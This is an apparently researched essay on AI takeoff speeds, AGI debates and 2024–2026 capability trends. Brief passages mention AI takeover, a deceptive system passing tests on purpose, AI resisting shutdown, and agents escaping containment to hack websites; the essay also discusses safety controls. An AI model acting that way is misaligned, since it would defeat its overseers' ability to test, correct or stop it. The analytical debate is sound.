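In a paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take an intelligence explosion seriously but deny that everything depends on alignment. They think that once AI matches human researchers, it will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, unless people agree to slow down.

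As an illustration, they squeeze the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. History would turn out the same if everything sped up equally, but people would still think, learn and negotiate at their old pace, as if they were living through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

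They call a development a grand challenge if the way people handle it would change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their list has ten entries:

- AI takeover, in which misaligned systems disempower people;
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals;
- concentration of power, for example through a robot army that never disobeys its leader;
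- value lock-in, in which a group makes its own views permanent;
- AI agents and digital minds, including who is liable for what agents do and whether AI systems have moral status;
- space governance, including who may claim resources beyond Earth;
- new competitive pressures, which could reward the most reckless companies and countries;
- epistemic disruption, in which AI spreads falsehoods or makes people distrust good arguments;
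- abundance, where the challenge is to create great wealth and share it widely;
- unknown unknowns.

Forethought argues that some challenges besides alignment need work now, because they may arrive before the AI that could help solve them. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that could have restored the balance. Forethought expects this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI could take power more easily with help from people who already have some. The argument for working only on alignment is that a misaligned superintelligence would make the other challenges irrelevant, and an aligned one could solve them. Forethought accepts this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

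Some opportunities also disappear if people wait. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits, since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has reached it first, that side no longer has this reason to share. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much.

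If every advance in AI is modest, governments may never agree that something serious is happening. They may therefore need to set a threshold themselves, even if AI has no natural one. Forethought suggests choosing a trigger point in advance, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers.

### Whether continuity makes a steep rise safer

People who expect runaway acceleration can accept that AI capability will grow continuously without being reassured by it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is almost level with those a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of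 them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question online in September 2021, as *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* recounts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look smooth at the time. The falling-cost example is predictable only because cost is clearly the measure to track and $100 is clearly the point that matters. Nobody knows the equivalent measure or point for an AI's ability to prevent people from shutting it down.

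*Four Phases of AGI* divides AI progress into four blurred bands: below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent. In these terms, a fast takeoff means that the moderately superhuman band is narrow. The essay gives a reason to expect a wide one. Large companies and governments employ hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, so AI that outperforms one person might still have to improve a great deal to outperform a whole society. But developers could run millions of copies of a human-level system, which would close part of that gap without any further improvement.

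Continuity helps if developers have time to study the intermediate systems and are willing to stop when the results are bad. On Davidson's timetable, a government that took two years to pass a law could pass one, perhaps two. The expected speed of takeoff also affects where to put effort. With a fast takeoff, much depends on whether a single developer gets the technical details right in advance. The slower the takeoff, the more worthwhile it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

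### Whether the industrial revolution is a fair comparison

Sceptics can object that comparing AI with the industrial revolution assumes rapid change without showing that it will happen. Industrialisation took generations. Karnofsky's definition specifies how large the transition must be but not how long it may take, and he said only that AI would "possibly quickly" transform the economy. If an equally large change took eighty years, schools, courts and governments would have many chances to adjust, and little might depend on decisions about any one model. Some economists also expect far smaller effects. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US GDP over ten years.

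Forethought argues that progress would be fast because it expects AI research effort to grow quickly enough to outweigh both diminishing returns and slow experiments. It also points out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth of progress could come mainly from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine made none.

This makes a century of progress in a decade more plausible, but it weakens the case that such progress would bring about the grand challenges. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, for example, did not bring asteroid mining any closer. Drone armies and space industry require factories, physical tests and launches, which are much harder to speed up. Forethought answers that AI could reuse old data, design far better experiments and eventually have robots carry them out. That is plausible, but building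 the robots would also take time.

The case for a steep rise in stakes is stronger for persuasion, power grabs and AI takeover than for space or new weapons, because the first three depend less on new factories. Even so, better technology may not decide the outcome. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* holds that whether AI surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology.

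## The views that no model will be a turning point

Someone can expect AI to bring as much change as the industrial revolution did and still doubt that any single model will bring it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In their view, AI is a tool people can keep control of, and it will spread through society over decades, as earlier tools did.

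*AI as Normal Technology* happened to appear two weeks after *AI 2027*, and many people have treated the two as opposite ends of a spectrum. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capability keeps rising quickly, so they don't treat a weak model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. How people use models after their release could count against it.

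### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI changes an economy in four stages. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, illustrated them with programming:

- Methods: models get better at writing code.
- Products: companies build coding agents, which turn that ability into something programmers can use.
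- Early adoption: programmers find out what works. Many began by casually prompting a model for whole programs, then learned that serious software needs a more disciplined approach.
- Adaptation: firms, professions and laws change. Companies might stop buying the same software as everyone else and make their own, for instance.

He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming, which adopted AI early.

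A better model directly advances only the first stage. Other factors limit how fast the later stages can go, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do only after suspecting an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of system that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as who is likely to commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

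Learning from experience is also slower outside a computer. Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop similar to a Go program playing against itself. Better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because early versions could not safely drive everywhere. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, may need its own loop.

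### The electric factory

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine, kept the rest of the layout and gained little. The large gains came once they used electricity's portability to arrange the factory around a production line. That required new buildings, different training and new ways of managing workers. The benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

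According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), factories moved from shafts and belts to a separate motor on each machine between 1880 and 1930. Devine found that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that its greater benefit was letting factories get more output from the same labour and capital.

Steam was also slow because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. The IMF (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that this delayed steam's gains until after 1830. If an industry makes up 3% of output and its productivity rises by 10% a year, it adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the growth of the whole economy.

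A new AI model, unlike electricity, can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it comes out, without anyone buying new equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology isn't the same as using it. In 2025, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5 raised that share by choosing the model automatically. They see this as evidence that products matter as much as capability. But it also suggests that use can grow very quickly once software makes the choice for people, which is harder to reconcile with decades of slow adaptation.

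### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case about safety rests on a different distinction, between capability, which is the ability to solve a given task correctly, and power, which is the ability to change the outside world. A model may be able to draft a perfect bank transfer, but whether it can move any money depends on the bank. *AGI is not a milestone*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, says that Amodei's description of powerful AI mixes the two, because it includes proving theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which require power. A laboratory cannot build power into a model by itself, because other people have to grant the access.

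People who fear losing control of AI mostly hope to make powerful systems safe by aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would stop capable AI from gaining that much power. They want firms to borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI.

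They think firms will mostly want this control because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, pulled ahead, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence. A system would also have to do well on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it.

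A deceptive system could pass the small tests on purpose, which is the treacherous turn that Bostrom described. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled whether it would. But a risk that may turn out to be zero can still deserve precautions now. If there is an even chance that the risk is zero and an even chance that it is 10%, the risk to plan for today is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers, and that governments should prefer measures that help no matter who turns out to be right.

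Hacking is a harder case for the distinction, because it is a capability that lets a system take power nobody gave it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites. AI agents have now done this. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the answer is better security, which they already recommend. But the limits on AI's power then hold only while defenders keep up with its capabilities, so a more capable successor could matter a great deal.

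They also leave military AI out of their analysis. An army facing a capable enemy may have stronger reasons than a company to hand power to a system before testing it properly.

### Why AGI would not be like the atomic bomb

*AGI is not a milestone* rejects the common comparison between the race to AGI and the Manhattan Project. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and its use helped to end a war and changed relations between countries. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AGI would have no such clear moment of success, because no particular level of capability has special significance, and no such immediate impact, because its effects would depend on years of adoption.

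The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI supports the first point. The second point also affects how countries should compete. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so secrets don't last. If adoption takes decades, a lead of a few months matters little, and the country that uses AI best will gain more than the one that builds AGI first. This reasoning would fail if a short lead let a country disable its rivals' defences or build a much larger lead.

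A threshold can matter even if nobody notices it at the time. An epidemic starts to grow when each infected person infects more than one other, but nothing visible happens that day. Recursive self-improvement could also begin unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it might produce some sudden effects and want early warning systems for it. They deny only that a declaration of AGI would provide the warning, since a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition.

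### Four separate dimensions

By July 2026, several companies said they were working towards recursive self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan took them seriously but complained that people treat it, AGI and superintelligence as near-automatic steps in one process. He compared them to sailors bound for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names as they get close. He distinguished four dimensions of progress, and held that none implies any of the others:

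- Recursive self-improvement could mean a model that tests thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the good ones, which he considers little more than automated tuning. It could also mean replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas go into AI.
- Humanlike AI would need creativity and judgment, which are hard to train because nobody has a clear test for them.
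- Economically transformative AI is already here, in the sense that existing models could transform the economy once people have dealt with reliability, regulation and the other barriers. He expects that to take a couple of decades.
- Superintelligence runs into limits outside the laboratory. Clinical trials would still take years, for example, and chaos theory rules out precise weather forecasts a year ahead.

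Narayanan is right that these are different things and that one can come without another. But one could still make the others much more likely, which is all that the case for runaway acceleration requires. For example, a model that improved its own training might also become better at designing drugs, even if the trials took as long as before.

Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, though they argued that outside bottlenecks would stop it from leading to superintelligence. These positions are compatible, but they leave the framework much less certain in the case that matters most to its opponents.

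In the keynote, Narayanan also expressed doubts about AI's creativity. He thought language models were nowhere near having the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects two unrelated fields. He suggested that people improve their basic concepts while working on a problem, which is why sleeping on it helps, and that today's models can't do this. He called these ideas hypotheses. The autumn's mathematical results, including the Riemann proof, make his doubts look too strong, at least for mathematics. The results fit better with his claim that AI does best at work that someone can verify, because proofs are among the most verifiable kinds of work.

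Narayanan's argument no longer depends on AI having limits in creativity, which he wrote in a September 2026 note that it might soon overcome. He pointed out that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need programmers, and the benefits for users remain unclear. He expects something similar in other fields, with people handing over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task and doing the less easily defined work between tasks themselves.

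He added that science as a whole seems to be slowing by most measures even as individual scientists produce more, and that this could get worse if everyone takes ideas from the same few models. He also said that human control could break down with "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without people, and thought this a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He largely shares this concern with people who fear an intelligence explosion, but he thinks such a loop is much further away than they do.

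Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, gives another reason to doubt that a leap will continue. If AI replaced all the world's lawyers by 2030, it couldn't replace them again in 2031, so sustained growth would require it to keep finding new things to transform. He thinks AI may soon solve nearly all the problems that mathematicians now find interesting. Progress would then fall back to the rate at which people can find new ones. That would be a step change in capability without runaway growth. The slowdown depends on AI being unable to find worthwhile problems itself, or on people losing interest in problems they can't understand.

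### Whether AI can surpass people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Someone from the distant past would think us superintelligent because of our knowledge and tools, although our brains are much the same. On this view, each improvement in AI also lets people do more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human partner adds hardly anything to a chess program, but they think few real-world tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation.

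In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions to test this view. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, one of the most detailed responses to their essay. He argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misses their point, because they were comparing AI with trained people who have modern data and tools, not with the unaided human brain.

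*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that the comparison is true almost by definition, since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person using it. It also draws the opposite lesson from chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a machine and for years said they were better than the machine alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. The essay's other examples, including AlphaFold's success at predicting the shapes of proteins, are harder to dismiss as matters of speed.

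The essay reports that language models had already become better forecasters than the median member of the public and were about a year of progress behind the best human forecasters. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. The experiment doesn't refute the original prediction, since people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Even so, a team's advantage will last only while the people in it can improve on what the AI would do alone.

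### What slow change does not rule out

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting, and that a transformation could take decades and still be unlike any before it.

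Even gradual change can be hard to undo. Factories took decades to electrify, but once owners had rebuilt them around electric motors, going back to steam would have been very expensive. Firms and governments could similarly come to depend on AI one sensible decision at a time. They would have more chances to notice errors than in a fast takeoff, but each step would make the earlier ones harder to reverse.

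AI may also do some of the work of adapting to AI, which would shorten the stage that Narayanan expects to take longest. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, hire the workers or invent the next source of power. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) writes that the whole dispute now depends on whether AI can eventually cover the full range of human abilities. He has not yet heard a reason why it couldn't, even when the job is managing other AI systems. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI still does badly, then train the next model on the recordings.

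The work between tasks that Narayanan describes would be the hardest part to record. If that work keeps shrinking as models improve, theahura is probably right. If new work of this kind appears as fast as AI takes over the old, the comparison with earlier technologies is more convincing.

Slow adoption delays only the effects that depend on adoption. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a stolen model without reorganising anything, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has it. The historical evidence is therefore a good reason to expect the wider economy to change slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect few sudden dangers.

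### Who gains from talk of AGI

Other critics focus more on who benefits from the belief that AI will change society than on how fast it will do so. One is the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of technology companies. In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise so large and vague can justify almost any expense or harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate on the grounds that AI has a better chance of solving climate change than people do.

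The institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into computing power, which favours the few companies that already control it. In the institute's view, this promise also makes AI's present course seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm current systems do. It also leads people to treat those who build AI as experts on medicine or education, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI. The institute thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they too present AI as all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

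In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's guiding goal, partly because it was "supercharging bad science". In an example from the AI Now Institute, companies support their claims about AGI with tests made up of closed questions with clear answers, which provide little evidence about whether a system could cure cancer.

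Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these concerns. They note that companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI, because their market value may partly depend on their promise to build it. They also think that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic misalignment.

A company's claim that AGI is near can serve its interests and still be true, though the motive affects how much weight the claim deserves. Suppose a firm would say that AGI was near 95% of the time if it was, and 90% of the time if it wasn't. Someone who thought the chance was 20% before hearing the firm should then think it is about 21%. The firm's statement is almost worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make it evidence that AGI is far away. To judge how near AGI is, people have to look at what the systems do, preferably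 in tests the company doesn't control.

Some of the evidence the institute relied on in 2025 is weaker now. It cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who held that models can only remix what people have already made, a claim that is very hard to maintain after AI's mathematical results of the past year. The argument from commercial interests also doesn't fit everyone who expects AGI to be dangerous. MIRI and Irving want AI development to stop or pause, which would hurt the companies' sales.

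The institute's complaint about expertise and political choice applies whether or not AGI is near. Governments shouldn't neglect present harms while they wait for AGI if it is far away, and they have even less reason to leave the decisions to the companies building it if it is close.

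## Do new models jump ahead of the trend?

One test for a step change in capability is whether a new model performs well above the trend set by earlier models. GPT-5 is the best-documented case because people had more than two years to say what they expected of it before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

### What people expected of GPT-5

Each earlier number had brought something new. Understanding AI, a newsletter, recalls that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics. GPT-3 could take on many tasks from a prompt alone, without retraining, and GPT-4 was so much better that competitors needed a year to catch up. OpenAI raised expectations further. Its head, Sam Altman, talked up GPT-5 for months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025), and the company presented it as an expert at PhD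 level. Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student, as Smith (2025) reports in *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*

GPT-5 got a lukewarm reception, partly for reasons that had little to do with its abilities. Fortune (2025) describes users who mourned the older models they had treated as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Many people blamed the new router, software that chose a model for each request. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* mentions misleading graphs and usage limits, but also a shortfall in ability on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where GPT-5 scored 9.9% and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 16%. The critic Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Understanding AI's reviewer found it the most capable model he had ever used, but not the breakthrough people expected from the name.

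He thought OpenAI had already released two models that could have been called GPT-5. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was roughly what people had expected GPT-5 to be, a much larger model than GPT-4 trained with far more computing power. Its results were so disappointing that OpenAI gave it a smaller number. The other was o1, announced in September 2024, which used reinforcement learning and long written reasoning and was far better than earlier models. OpenAI eventually used the name GPT-5 for a simpler version of the ChatGPT product. The largest advance since GPT-4 was therefore o1, which had come out almost a year before GPT-5 under a name outside the numbered series.

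### What the measurements found

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that the model should complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long. To measure this, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate reaches 50%. The time horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean that the model could do any two-hour piece of office work.

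Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Both gains fit the long-run trend. GPT-4 came about 34 months after GPT-3, and a 36-fold gain is about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.5 months. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and a 25-fold gain is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. By this measure, the rate of progress was almost the same both times, although some people who had been impressed by GPT-4 were disappointed by GPT-5.

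Few other measures cover the whole period. Epoch AI says GPT-3 could not score above zero on most newer benchmarks, and models were already close to full marks on most older ones before GPT-5. Its wider comparison therefore uses different benchmarks for each gap between models, and it acknowledges that the choice of benchmarks is subjective.

A gain can be large and still disappoint if people have already received most of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, in an edition from around the end of 2025, shows how OpenAI got from GPT-4 to GPT-5:

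| Model | Released | Index score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 2.5 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 6.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 7.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.2 |

Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gained 24 points, while someone who had been using o3 gained about 3. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, GPT-5 would have looked like an enormous leap, although the technology would have been the same. Frequent releases make the total progress harder to notice, and a long gap before a release makes progress look more sudden than it was. The scores in the table are less exact than they look. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 is about 115 to 133, and some models' scores have changed by a point or more between editions.

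Time horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, such as those from ignoring people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's horizon anywhere between one hour and a little over five. Trends in time horizon are therefore better evidence than any one model's figure.

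### Smooth laws and sudden abilities

Developers have good reason to expect pretraining to improve smoothly. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls as a power law in the computing power, data and number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a result that the software podcast CoRecursive discusses. For computing power *C*, the law was roughly

loss = *k* × *C*^−0.05

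where *k* is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next 11% takes another tenfold increase. The exponent depends on the data and the design of the model, but some of these relationships held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which lets developers forecast the loss of a large model from much smaller ones.

Loss is an average over huge numbers of predictions, but people buy models for what they can do. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, models over a wide range of sizes scored close to zero on arithmetic with numbers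 of a few digits, and then scores improved sharply in larger models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Most of the tests that showed jumps gave credit only for a perfect answer or for ranking the right option first. When Schaeffer and his colleagues measured how far the arithmetic answers were from the correct ones, the sudden jump became a steady improvement.

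Suppose a task needs ten correct steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Its success rate on the task rises to 20% at 85% accuracy per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Per-step accuracy rises by five points each time, but success on the whole task rises by 9 points, then 15, then 25. Someone who tested only the whole task might report a sudden new ability, even though scoring each step would show steady improvement.

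Schaeffer and colleagues were right that such a jump does not show a sudden change inside the model. But users often care about the all-or-nothing score they objected to. One fatal error stops a computer program from running, and one false step invalidates a proof. A smooth rise in capability can therefore produce a sudden rise in usefulness, and this may be the most common kind of jump.

The programmer Willison (2026) described such a jump in coding. He felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of 2025, were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but had tipped "across an invisible capability line" beyond which many much harder problems became possible. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher similarly says progress feels sudden because developers reduced the error rate at each step until the tools were reliable enough to be useful.

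On this account, people could in principle predict jumps if they knew the relevant steps and could measure them in advance, but they rarely can for a new kind of work. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI published its loss data in November 2026, Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

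### The acceleration of 2024

The pace of a trend can also change, and for anyone planning safeguards, a lasting change matters much more than one surprising model. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 5 points puts the field four months ahead, and it stays four months ahead. If the annual rise doubles to 30 points instead, the field is a year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two.

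Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such changes in four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the later results, added another data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing an elaborate curve just because it fits results already known.

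Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. Its simpler analysis finds that record scores on the Capabilities Index grew 90% faster from April 2024. The equivalent figure for time horizons is 40%, from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports a larger change, from doubling every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) to doubling about every three and a half months for models from 2025 alone (about tenfold a year).

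WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

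The 2024 acceleration is therefore well supported, but it is probably narrower than a single index makes it look. It also seems to have come from a change of method that spread gradually through the industry. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 while Anthropic's didn't, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If each company roughly doubled its pace once, that doesn't amount to two doublings for the industry, and Anthropic's recent speed-up might be the same change of method, adopted a year later.

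METR instead attributed Anthropic's speed-up mostly to AI helping with the research in its November report, as Davidson (2026) recounts in *Updates from METR report*. The data do not settle the shape of the change. METR drew a single steeper line through Anthropic's scores, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, the company's larger line of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

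### OpenAI's 2026 loss data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same text, which it took from its own code and kept out of training. Pachocki considers prediction the source of most of a model's intelligence, and thinks other techniques mainly harness it.

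In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Because loss is the average of −ln *p*, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February and about 17% a year afterwards. On these two lines, OpenAI's loss fell by more between February and mid-November 2026 than it had in all the years since GPT-3.5. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

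Scaling laws make this surprising. Under a power law, the speed at which loss falls depends on the percentage growth in computing power, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. If that total had been doubling every year, making loss fall seven times as fast would require seven doublings a year, a 128-fold increase that no company can sustain for long by buying chips.

A LessWrong user offers a simple explanation in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on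 it.

The shape of the curve supports gw. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the large fall in loss began with GPT-5.3. If the flat stretch is the anomaly, the better comparison is with the average over the whole period, about 0.045 a year on METR's two lines. The fall since February would still be more than three times as fast, but a good deal of it would be catching up. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again, once the catching up is done. A lasting cause, such as AI doing more of the research, would keep it falling quickly.

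Some of the break could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is fairly short. Don't Worry About the Vase also points to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 500. The average penalty per token is 0.50 if the tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, but about 0.56 if it divides it into 900. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. The change alone could not have caused a fall that started two years later.

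The choice of test text might matter more. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the amount of code in the training data as an example of the dull adjustments that still improve pretraining. The test text is code, so adding code to the training data could lower this loss more than it lowers the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka nonetheless thinks the figures settle whether pretraining had stopped improving, and they do seem to settle it for pretraining at OpenAI.

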